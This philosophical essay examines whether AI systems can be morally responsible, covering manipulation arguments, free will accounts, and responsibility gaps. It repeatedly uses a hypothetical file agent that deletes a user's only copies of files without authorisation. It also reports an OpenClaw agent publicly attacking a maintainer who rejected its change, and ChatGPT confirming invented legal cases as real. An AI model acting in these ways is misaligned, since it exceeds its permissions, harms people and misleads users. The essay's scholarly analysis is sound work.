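This doesn't show that Plum is responsible in Case 1, but McKenna doesn't need to show that. Pereboom has the burden of proof because he presents the four cases as an argument against compatibilism, so he needs a starting point that people who haven't already rejected it will accept. If an open-minded person can just as reasonably start with Case 4 and reason back to Case 1, the argument gives them no reason to reject compatibilism.

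But being undecided about Case 4 gives someone little reason to be undecided about the other cases. Someone might have no opinion about determinism and still be quite sure that the man under remote control in Case 1 isn't responsible. If the cases don't differ, that verdict should settle Case 4 too. So McKenna has to make such people less sure about Case 1. He argues that our reactions developed along with our ordinary practices, so we should expect them to be indecisive in very different circumstances. He also appeals to people whose values change radically without their foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report. An unexpected conversion doesn't usually lead us to excuse the convert's later conduct. But nobody else plans most conversions, so they are weak evidence about responsibility after a change that someone else planned.

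McKenna's argument works better for agents that somebody designed from the start. A defender of designed agents only has to argue from Case 4 back to Case 2, where Fischer stops, and can leave out Case 1, in which the neuroscientists press buttons.

### Todd's objection and Fischer's answer

Patrick Todd argued in 2011 that opponents of compatibilism need to show only that Ernie is less blameworthy than he would otherwise have been, not that he isn't responsible at all, as they had been trying to show. If Diana's role makes him less blameworthy, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic universe, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept that.

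This makes the hard line harder to believe, because its defenders have to say both that Ernie is responsible and that he deserves as much blame as if no goddess had planned his crime. Cova's murder study gives Todd some support, since most people held the designed Bill responsible, but less responsible than an ordinary Bill.

De Marco and Cyr describe several possible responses. A compatibilist can maintain that Ernie is fully to blame, or can find a relevant difference between him and everyone else. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney instead accept that determinism might reduce blame, and say that this is consistent with compatibilism, which holds only that determined people can be responsible. That seems logically correct, but it leaves compatibilists to explain how much less blame everybody deserves.

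Martin Montminy and Daniel Tinney explain reduced blame differently. They argue that Plum in Case 1 is less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer because doing the right thing is harder for him. He holds back in only a small proportion of the nearby possible situations where he could kill for gain. By this measure, whether the file agent has a partial excuse depends on why it deletes files in 0.1% of ambiguous requests. If every request carries the same small risk, the agent holds back in nearly all the nearby situations and has no excuse of this kind. If it deletes nearly every time it meets a certain kind of odd folder, holding back was hard for it in the bookkeeper's case, if anything can be hard for such a program.

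Fischer answers a more general complaint, that stories like Ernie's make compatibilism harder to accept. He argues that they show at most that a designed agent doesn't differ from an ordinary determined one. Compatibilists already believe that the ordinary agent can be responsible, so saying the same about the designed agent makes their view no harder to accept. The same reasoning applies to degrees of blame, so if John and Mary's son deserves full blame, Diana's Ernie does too.

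Fischer admits that an opponent can reverse this argument and conclude that the ordinary case is as worrying as Diana's. He calls the result a dialectical stalemate and compares it with scepticism about the external world. We can start from our inability to rule out being brains in vats and end up doubting that we know anything about the world, or start from things we plainly know and reject the doubt. Neither starting point has priority. Fischer believes in compatibilism for other reasons, and offers this argument only to remove an objection.

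That answer should satisfy a convinced compatibilist, but it does less for someone undecided, who is still unsure about the ordinary case and might well become more doubtful on learning that it is like Diana's. McKenna addressed his argument to the same undecided person, so Todd's objection weakens his argument more than Fischer's.

Todd also considers a case in which God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones. It would seem outrageous for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Matt King objects that it seems outrageous because God in particular is blaming Ernie, whereas Todd's explanation would make it wrong for anyone to blame him. King seems to be right. It would be absurd for the developer of the file agent to reproach it for losing the bookkeeper's accounts, but mostly because the developer is the one reproaching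 it.

### Whether history matters

These disagreements stem from a dispute about whether an agent's responsibility depends on its past. On a non-historical account, two agents who are exactly alike now and act alike in the same circumstances are equally responsible. On a historical account, a responsible agent must also have the right sort of past, or at least not the wrong sort.

Mele illustrates the choice with two characters. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but part of him disapproved. He freely set out to get rid of that part and succeeded, and he later stalks and kills a man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed. Overnight, psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees no good reason not to, and does it. On Frankfurt's account, they are equally to blame.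 Most people would want to say that Sally has an excuse, and on a historical account she does, because the psychologists bypassed her ability to judge the new values before she took them on.

McKenna at one time proposed a compromise on which manipulated people like Sally are just as responsible for what they do afterwards as anyone else, but are responsible for fewer things, because they aren't responsible for their characters. Chuck and Sally are both responsible for committing murder, but Chuck is also responsible for making himself a murderer. If the same holds for a designed system with the necessary abilities, the system would be responsible for its actions and its developer would be responsible for its character.

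Historical accounts can excuse Sally, but they have trouble excusing Ernie. Diana finished her work before he was born, so he had no developed abilities for her to bypass. De Marco and Cyr say this is a general worry about soft-line replies, because an opponent can probably invent a manipulated agent who meets whatever condition a philosopher proposes. Mele thinks compatibilists should hold Ernie responsible, even if they excuse people like Sally.

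Some philosophers try to excuse Ernie by focusing on the other agent in the story. Robyn Repko Waller, for instance, thinks someone deserves less blame for an action if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the first person had arranged for the other to intend it. On this view, Ernie deserves less blame, but John and Mary's accidental son has no such excuse. The view doesn't obviously excuse the file agent, since nobody at the developer intended the deletions.

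Gudmunsen thinks that Hakli and Mäkelä missed this part of the debate. Frankfurt and Fischer agree with them that being determined doesn't rule out autonomy, but think that designed agents can be responsible. To answer Frankfurt and Fischer, Hakli and Mäkelä would need a historical condition that ordinary people meet and designed agents fail.

For AI systems, the dispute is about whether a model's training history could ever excuse what it does. Suppose two developers happen to produce models with identical weights, one by training a model from scratch and the other by rewriting the values of a model that already had its own. On a non-historical account, if one model is responsible for what it does, so is the other, although training records can help investigators work out what the models are like. On a historical account, the model whose values were rewritten might have an excuse that no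 test of its behaviour could reveal.

### Gudmunsen on designing responsible agents

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. He takes the debate about design cases to be the closest parallel to the question about machines. He uses several of the philosophers' replies to those cases to place the corresponding positions in machine ethics, and argues that each reply allows responsible agents to be designed. But each also constrains the designer, some much more severely than others, so how hard it is to make a responsible agent depends on which reply is right.

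"All mainstream theories" can't include Pereboom's scepticism, because if nobody deserves blame then designed agents don't either. The claim is plausible for other theories. On the hard-line views of Frankfurt and Watson, a developer only has to make an agent with the right abilities, by any method that works. That may be extremely difficult, but it is an engineering problem. Fischer's position also restricts the method, because the developer mustn't produce the agent by overriding one that already exists.

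Soft-line theorists who excuse Ernie set developers the hardest task. If Ernie is excused because another agent was behind his actions, a developer has to make an agent without being behind what it does. In his earlier thesis, Gudmunsen defended a condition of this kind. Systems made by traditional machine learning fail it, and he recommended letting artificial agents evolve instead. Responsible designed agents are possible on such a view, but nobody has made one, and ordinary training won't produce one.

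### A system trained by rewards

To test the claim about training, suppose a later version of the file agent can understand and weigh reasons. One developer writes the agent's rules by hand, including a rule to ask before deleting the only copy of a file. Another trains the agent with rewards instead.

On a hard-line view, the difference between the methods matters only insofar as they produce different agents. The hand-written rule covers the cases its author thought of. Reward training might produce an agent that holds back because the owner could lose something irreplaceable, or one that has only learned to ask whenever a request looks like those in training. The two agents could get the same scores. A developer could try to tell them apart by having a user mention in passing, in words unlike any used in training, that a folder has no backup. The first agent should notice, but the second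 may keep deleting. Reward training may therefore be a better way than hand-written rules to make a responsible agent, but its success is harder to check.

On Fischer's view, the timing of training matters. Reward training usually comes after pretraining, and the updates change the model's weights without its agreement. If the pretrained model only predicts text and has no values or way of reasoning of its own, the rewards help create the agent, and its case is like Plum's in Case 2. If it is already an agent, each later round of training looks more like what the psychologists did to Sally. The clearest example would be an update to a system that had worked for users for a year. Training out the unauthorised deletions before release could leave the system responsible for its conduct, while the same correction a year later might give it an excuse.

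Frankfurt would probably regard that as a reason to stop making responsibility depend on an agent's history. A defender of Fischer could reply that the same is true of people, since teaching a child to be careful is nothing like rewiring a careless adult. The reply would be more convincing if anyone could say when, during training, a model becomes an agent. A child at least has a long period in which it grows more able to question what its parents tell it. A developer who wanted to respect Fischer's condition could imitate that by making later changes through reasons the system could assess, but would have to accept that the system might reject them.

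## The view that present AI systems make no choices of their own

Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible, but everyone in that debate accepts that he deliberates and then acts on purpose. Some philosophers and engineers doubt that any present AI system does either. If they are right, developers can't take away a system's freedom, because it has none, and the file agent bears no responsibility for the bookkeeper's accounts. It would still be an open question how to divide the responsibility among the people involved.

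### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues for this view in five steps:

1. Only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to treat one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and that capacity, so they lack this free will.
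5. Therefore, language models are not morally responsible.

He supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives a friend with someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, which the friend can ask him to defend or take back.

In the second premise, "intentionality" means being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Someone who makes a promise needs the intrinsic kind, because she has to understand what she has promised and be able to tell later whether she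 has done it.

The third premise doesn't require indeterminism, and Keshet thinks compatibilists can accept it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth, which he defends by describing how language models work. They are trained on which words follow which, whether or not the words are true, and a model never endorses one output or disowns another, even when it samples tokens. He says the same of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce several explanations and settle on the most frequent one, but he doesn't think this is weighing reasons.

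Keshet is right that drawing a token at random isn't choosing. But someone who thinks that models choose can say that the choice happens before the draw. By the time the software drew a token in Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the model had already made looking up the order far more likely than denying the request. If anything in such a system weighs the options, it is whatever produces these probabilities.

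### Whether the argument proves too much

Keshet says that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise what a language model does. A well-informed observer might be able to describe people in the same way. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) mentions that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else at restaurants. His friends could assign this a probability close to 100%, and if they knew enough about his brain and surroundings, they might be able to assign probabilities to everything else he does. He would still be choosing his drinks. If such a description ruled out choice, it would rule out human choice too, a conclusion Keshet doesn't want.

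He could reply that the description leaves out something about List, such as his dislike of alcohol and his intention to order water, whereas a model has nothing of that kind to leave out. But this can't be established from the mapping, which gives only the probability of each output for each input, because two very different systems could share it. One might look up its answers in an enormous table, while the other works them out from an internal representation of the situation. Telling them apart would require examining their internal workings.

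List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably track where places are and when things happened. List also cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict tokens may well acquire beliefs, because an accurate map of the world helps it predict. Knowing where cities are is very different from keeping a promise, so this work doesn't show that a model can make a commitment. But it weakens the inference from what training rewards to what the model has learned. People likewise have many true beliefs, even though natural selection doesn't reward true beliefs for their own sake.

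Keshet's argument therefore needn't prove too much, but only because of its claim about intrinsic intentionality, since sampling and probabilities add little to the argument. For the claim about intentionality he relies on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who argued that symbols get their meaning from contact with the world through the senses and action. List would answer Searle with Daniel Dennett's observation that people consist of trillions of cells, none of which has a mind. Harnad's point is easier to test, because a robot that learned its words by handling things would have some of the contact he requires.

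Keshet treats some bad behaviour as evidence against agency, though he wouldn't accept good behaviour as proof of it. For example, a model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions. This particular objection would no longer apply to a system that kept to its commitments across conversations, noticed when it had broken one, and tried to put things right.

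An AI system's ability to talk well about morality is, on its own, weak evidence that it makes choices of its own. The post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that before language models, anything that could give reasons could also be held to account for them, so nobody had needed to test for the two separately. A file agent that explains well why deleting the accounts was wrong may only have learned how people write such explanations.

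### Optimisation and norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the problem lies in optimisation. For Sarma, a norm is a standard that applies even in situations no rule foresaw, such as not asserting things without good evidence. To be governed by norms, a system has to treat some boundaries as closed rather than trading them off against benefits, and it has to stop when it is about to cross one, even if carrying on has the highest expected value.

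Sarma argues that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can do neither. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first is trained to get high scores from the second. The score combines accuracy, politeness and safety in a single number, so a little more of one can always make up for a little less of another. Even an enormous penalty wouldn't amount to a prohibition, because a system that maximises its score would still weigh the penalty against other things.

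In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said yes. Sarma says the system was working as designed, because its training favoured answers that looked helpful and confident.

That may well explain the lawyers' trouble, but it doesn't show that no trained model could respond to norms. Sarma's argument works only if maximising an objective determines everything the system does, and a released model has no reward function to maximise. A process that scores everything on one scale can also produce something that doesn't weigh everything on that scale. Natural selection roughly scores organisms by how many descendants they leave, yet it produced human beings, who Sarma thinks can treat some acts as forbidden.

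An AI system with a 0.1% rate of unauthorised deletion may treat such deletion as forbidden and occasionally fail, or it may equally treat it as a drawback that benefits can outweigh. Training can't reduce the probability of a deletion to zero, but that doesn't settle which is true. An honest person who regards theft as out of the question may still have some small chance of stealing something one day.

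Sarma contrasts a human pilot, who stops when the instruments contradict each other, with an autopilot that carries on optimising. But the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected in 2009 when the airspeed readings became inconsistent. Nobody would say this shows that the autopilot was governed by norms, so stopping isn't sufficient evidence that a system is. A better test would be to give the file agent increasingly strong incentives to delete files without asking. If unauthorised deletions rose steadily with the incentive, the agent would seem to be weighing the need for permission against the incentive. If the rate hardly changed, even in situations unlike those in training, that would be some evidence of a closed boundary.

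### Human goals

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency. A minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings, acts by itself, and acts according to some goal or norm. Her example is a program that monitors users' mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and err on the side of overestimating the risk of self-harm. It can also set sub-goals. But the goal that explains this behaviour, getting people to seek help, belongs to the designers. Popa thinks that AI systems, unlike adult humans, don't pursue goals of their own and so can't be morally responsible.

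But a goal can belong to more than one party. A hospital and the doctor it employs both want their patients to recover. Diana wanted Ernie to perform a certain act, and he judged it best and performed it for his own reasons. So Popa needs to show not only that people gave a system its goals, but also that the system hasn't made those goals its own, which raises Keshet's second premise again.

Her account handles the file agent well in one respect. The deletion served nobody's goal, so she can treat it as a failure to do what the designers wanted, and look for the cause in how they designed, trained and tested the agent. But this kind of explanation makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against her. The obvious evidence would be a system that sets its own ultimate goals, which most approaches couldn't do, according to a 2019 review she cites. If a system began to pursue something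 its developer never intended, she could call that independence or another malfunction, and its behaviour might not show which was right.

### Feeling and moral understanding

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. If a woman asks one of them to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, the zombie moves. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. Véliz thinks algorithms are in a similar position, since their "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached, and none of those items matter to them.

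She thinks an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to understand what harming someone means, but it need not have felt the same pain as the other person. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. She doesn't think intelligence can replace having felt pleasure and pain, and she points to psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse and so can't appreciate morality.

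Véliz also wrote, before ChatGPT, that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. That claim now needs qualifying, because a user can change what a language model does next by telling it that a folder has no backup, without changing its program. This does not undermine her main argument, since the zombie in it also changes what it does when someone speaks to it.

The claim that every moral reason depends on feeling is more doubtful. The bookkeeper's complaint is mostly that the agent destroyed something of hers that she couldn't replace, and it isn't obvious that one must have felt pain to understand that. Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without sentiments. A critic could accept that beliefs alone aren't enough but suggest that an unfelt state might motivate an agent as sentiments do. Véliz answers that an agent must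 feel the pull of a reason, which is what the critic disputes.

P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" leads to a similar view by different reasoning. Strawson held that whether people are responsible depends on whether resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes toward them are appropriate. These attitudes respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. If a man knocks us over because somebody pushed him, we excuse him, since he has shown no ill will. We exempt small children altogether because they don't yet have the capacities that such attitudes presuppose.

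Applied to machines, this allows only "strong AI" to be responsible, which here means a system that behaves like us and also has an inner life, including emotions and the ability to recognise resentment as a demand for better treatment. "Weak AI" has no will that could be good or ill, so it is exempt from responsibility however well it imitates these things.

It is difficult to tell them apart. We can't observe our neighbours' minds directly either, but they have bodies and histories like ours, and they didn't learn to talk by predicting billions of other people's sentences. Researchers who study octopuses attribute a human-like capacity only when nothing else explains the behaviour, and that cautious standard would help here. By that standard, an emotional response that the file agent's training didn't explain would be stronger evidence than an apology, which the agent could have learned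 from human text.

### Functional free will

List thinks the critics require too much, at least for free will. He defines free will by three conditions, and for each he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think a system meets it.

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. Stable internal representations that explain its behaviour would be evidence of this.
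- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it. The evidence is that the best explanation of what it does describes it as selecting among options.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does. The evidence is that its actions change systematically when those states change.

List argues that even deterministic software can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may leave only one possible next step. But a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail, so it fits many circuit states, some of which lead to one action and some to another. At that level, more than one action is possible. List needs this argument because, unlike some compatibilists, he insists on real alternatives. A sceptic might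 object that the alternatives exist only because the description is vague. List answers that human agency also exists only at the higher level, and that sciences such as economics can't do without it.

Under List's conditions, a system has free will only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. He therefore denies free will to chess computers and thermostats. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move that best serves its goals, or a thermostat as wanting the room to be warmer, but mechanical explanations work just as well for both.

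Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some AI agents already meet the conditions for free will. The agents he considers combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. They set goals, plan how to reach them and adjust their plans in response to feedback. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and some killer drones. The drones are fictional, so they can illustrate his conditions but can't show that any real system meets them. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we need to assume such agents have free will in order to understand and predict them. On List's test, we need that assumption only if no simpler explanation would do as well. Helping us predict the agents isn't enough, because assuming that a chess computer wants to win also helps to predict it.

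Kasirzadeh and McGeer offer a different reason for taking learning systems seriously in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. They distinguish a vase's fragility, which the vase did nothing to acquire, from a dog's ability to sit on command, which the dog acquired through practice and feedback. They argue that reinforcement learning can give a system abilities more like the dog's, while systems built from logical rules have only dispositions like the vase's. But the dog was trying to do something when it practised, and Keshet disputes whether a model tries to do anything during training. The dog also loses its ability if nobody keeps up the training, whereas a released model's weights stay the same.

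List and Martela disagree with Keshet more about whether present AI systems make choices than about blame. List says that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. Martela, quoted in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, says that developers pass on their own moral convictions to the systems they instruct, and he wants developers to know enough moral philosophy to do this well.

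Even if the file agent has free will in List's sense, it may not have exercised it when it deleted the bookkeeper's accounts. For List, a mental state controls an action only if the action wouldn't have happened without that state and would happen again with it in similar circumstances. If every ambiguous request carries the same small risk, the agent had much the same beliefs and goals in the 999 cases where it asked first, so those states didn't make the difference, and the deletion was more like a slip than a choice. But if the agent deleted the accounts because it mistook an oddly named folder for temporary files, its belief did make the difference, and the deletion was its own action in List's sense. An engineer could investigate by renaming the folder and running the request many times.

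## The view that no one is responsible

If the file agent makes no choices of its own, it can't be to blame for the bookkeeper's loss. Some philosophers think its developer can't be to blame either, since nobody there could have predicted or prevented that particular deletion. There would then be a responsibility gap, because no one would be responsible for the loss.

### Matthias on machines that learn

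In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts with ordinary machines. Someone who burns her house down while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because she had no control over the explosion. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

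Matthias then supposes that the rover learns. It stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, with estimates of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command to go there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait.

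The argument behind these examples runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The maker of a machine that learns in use can't predict or control everything it will do.
3. Often the operator can't either, because the machine is faster or better informed.
4. So there are machine actions for which neither the maker nor the operator is responsible.

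There is a responsibility gap only if the machine isn't responsible either. Matthias attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine but says little about whether we could blame it, so his argument needs support from one like Keshet's or Véliz's. He sets determinism aside because he thinks the practical problem is the same whether or not it is true. It wouldn't matter for his purposes whether the random numbers used in sampling came from a deterministic program or physical noise.

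He thinks makers lose control by degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. Someone who trains a neural network gets a large table of weights that nobody can read directly, and has to test the network to find out what it has learned. If the network goes on learning in use, the tests go out of date. An autonomous agent also acts where its maker can't see it, and the maker may not hear about a mistake until much later.

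The file agent is a neural network that operates out of its developer's sight, but its weights stay fixed after release. The developer can therefore test the same model that users will get, which the elevator's manufacturer could not do. This removes one of Matthias's main reasons for thinking the maker has lost control, but not the others, because no test will include every folder the agent will handle.

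### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers the machine's own responsibility at length. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge in this case.

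Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. More importantly for him, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

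The commanding officer is a more natural candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow agrees that the same may be true of an autonomous weapon if calling it autonomous only means that it is hard to predict. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

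The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can blame only what we could punish, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its parts would count only if the robot suffered in a way that would make us feel remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in this way. If they did, he adds, sending them to war would no longer spare anyone, because we would have to care about their deaths as we do about soldiers'.

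He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but too immature to be responsible for what they do. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

This argument does not easily apply to the file agent. Sparrow says that mere randomness doesn't make a machine autonomous, so if the agent carries the same small risk on every request, it is in the same category as artillery. His point about warnings is more useful to the developer, which could try to escape responsibility by telling users about the 0.1% rate. That seems fair when the buyer is an army that can run its own trials and choose another weapon, but less fair to the bookkeeper if the warning was on page 40 of the terms of service, or if she had no way to protect her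 files.

### Promises with nobody behind them

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that move around or shoot. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that machines that talk create a separate responsibility gap. Statements and promises give one person a claim on another. If a man promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you have a complaint against him that your neighbours don't have. If the file agent had told the bookkeeper that it would ask before deleting anything, it wouldn't be obvious who broke that promise.

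Several philosophers, including Philip Nickel, answer that the machine speaks on behalf of the people or company behind it. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he thinks the answer fails for chatbots that keep learning from their users. He imagines a future Alexa that comes with a warning that it needs about a year to get to know its owner. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, since the device is still learning and mistakes are part of that. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for this mistake, although it would be if such mistakes continued long after the device should have learned. The chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anyone an apology either.

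According to Löhr, we must then either extend the concept of responsibility to some chatbots or say that they don't really speak, which would leave us with no way to describe what they do. He prefers the first option. The second seems less troubling than he suggests, because we can already describe promises that bind nobody, such as an actor's promise of marriage on stage. The main difficulty is that the audience doesn't rely on the actor's promise, whereas the bookkeeper may have skipped a backup because the agent said it would ask.

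Löhr's oven example also depends on the owner having bought something that was still learning. A developer that trains a finished model to promise to ask first, knowing that it will break this promise once in a thousand times, is more like a shop that prints a guarantee on every box and expects to let a few customers down. The shop owes something to each of those customers. The idea that the machine speaks for the company works well here, but less well when the agent improvises a promise that nobody at the developer meant to offer, such as reminding the bookkeeper of her sister's birthday.

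### What practitioners say

These arguments rely mostly on imagined cases, but Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, studied what people who work with AI say about accountability, by which they mean having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. They analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 with a technical background, 7 with a legal one and 7 with a mixed social and technical one. The interviews averaged 48 minutes and came from an earlier project on AI accountability. One researcher sorted interview passages into themes, and the whole team discussed disagreements and revised the themes during the analysis.

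The researchers ended up with 20 themes in nine categories, which they divided into three groups according to where the failure comes from.

| Source of the failure | Kinds of unaccountability |
|---|---|
| Structural | Many people and organisations share the work; the actor is one that nobody can punish; the rules are unclear or practitioners don't know them |
| Technological | Nobody can explain or trace the output; the system acts too fast or changes too much for people to oversee; the actor lacks moral capacities |
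| Normative | People shift blame to others or to the AI; organisations present AI as inevitable or beyond control; profit and speed come first |

One AI engineer said that in traditional software you can trace a problem to, say, line 300 of a file, whereas AI systems "are all probabilistic systems", so it is difficult to say who is to blame. But this remark is about finding causes, and the developer of the file agent could know that the agent deletes files without permission in 0.1% of ambiguous requests even if it never finds anything like a line 300. Another interviewee's question was closer to Matthias's. They asked whether a developer is still accountable if it only set the initial parameters and the model then learned from new data for six months.

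Practitioners talked about unclear rules more than about technology. The researchers assigned 38 interview passages to unclear or contested regulation and 47 to the spread of responsibility within and between organisations, compared with 16 to opacity and 10 to the difficulty of tracing an outcome to its cause. These figures can't show how common each problem is, because the original interviews weren't designed to cover all of them and one interviewee could account for several passages.

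Nguyen and colleagues also applied their 20 themes to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of them. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of a popular programming library after he rejected a change it had proposed. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. OpenClaw agents can also edit a file that shapes their own behaviour, so their behaviour can drift after release even if their weights never change. This gives them some of the unpredictability that Matthias described in his elevator example.

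The researchers define their subject as conditions under which nobody can achieve accountability, however hard they try, unless the arrangements change. They say that better allocation of roles could deal with the spread of responsibility inside a company, and that new rules or incentives could in principle deal with many of the other conditions. The only thing they consider impossible under any arrangement is making an AI system itself accountable, since it can't experience punishment or remorse. Even then, they say, the law could make people liable regardless of fault. Löhr separates cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which somebody is but we don't know who. The OpenClaw incident looks like the second kind, since somebody was running the agent.

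### Accidents, many hands and a confused concept

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology has created a responsibility gap, so he disagrees both with those who want to scale back AI because of the gap and with those who hope to bridge it. Löhr reports that Tigard, like Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, objects that many of the usual examples are simply accidents. A responsibility gap requires a situation in which we would normally look for someone to blame, and we might not do that when an elevator makes an executive late. Matthias had already said much the same about the rover in the sandstorm. He thinks learning machines are different because they will produce such cases constantly, but a large number of accidents isn't in itself a new kind of problem.

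In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we think of an AI system's agency. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. On either view, the bookkeeper's case would resemble an oil spill or a bank failure more than Matthias suggests. Matthias has since turned his attention to companies, and The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

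Another complaint is that people who argue about the gap don't all mean the same thing by it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares the definitions in use, concludes that the concept is defective, and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin 2024) accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are new or that they threaten anything we should care about. Like Pereboom, Gogoshin thinks society can encourage responsible behaviour and reduce harm without finding anyone who deserves blame, and points out that our blaming practices also cause harm.

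### When the developer knows the rate

Most of Matthias's examples involve makers who are surprised by what their machines do, but the file agent's developer expected about 2,000 unauthorised deletions a year. Matthias admits in a footnote that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically. But he says knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible.

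Requiring the developer to guarantee how the agent will behave asks for too much. A surgeon who knows that 2% of patients die in a certain operation can't guarantee that the next patient will live, but we can still ask whether she was right to operate. So the footnote doesn't show that the developer lacked the knowledge or control needed to be responsible for releasing the agent.

One of Matthias's own examples supports this. Programmers build a system to detect lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and they make it err towards finding cancer because missing a real case is worse than raising a false alarm. Matthias says we can't justly blame them for the false alarms if the machine's limits were clear beforehand, because society has accepted the risk for the sake of the benefits. He may be right not to blame them, but if so, it is because they chose well when they decided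 which mistake the machine would make more often. They had a good deal of control over the pattern of errors, though none over which healthy patients would get a false alarm.

Matthias also allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, though he calls this a different point and adds that there might have been no safe alternative. The file agent's developer did have a safe alternative, which was to make the agent move files to a folder from which users could restore them. The bookkeeper would then have got her accounts back.

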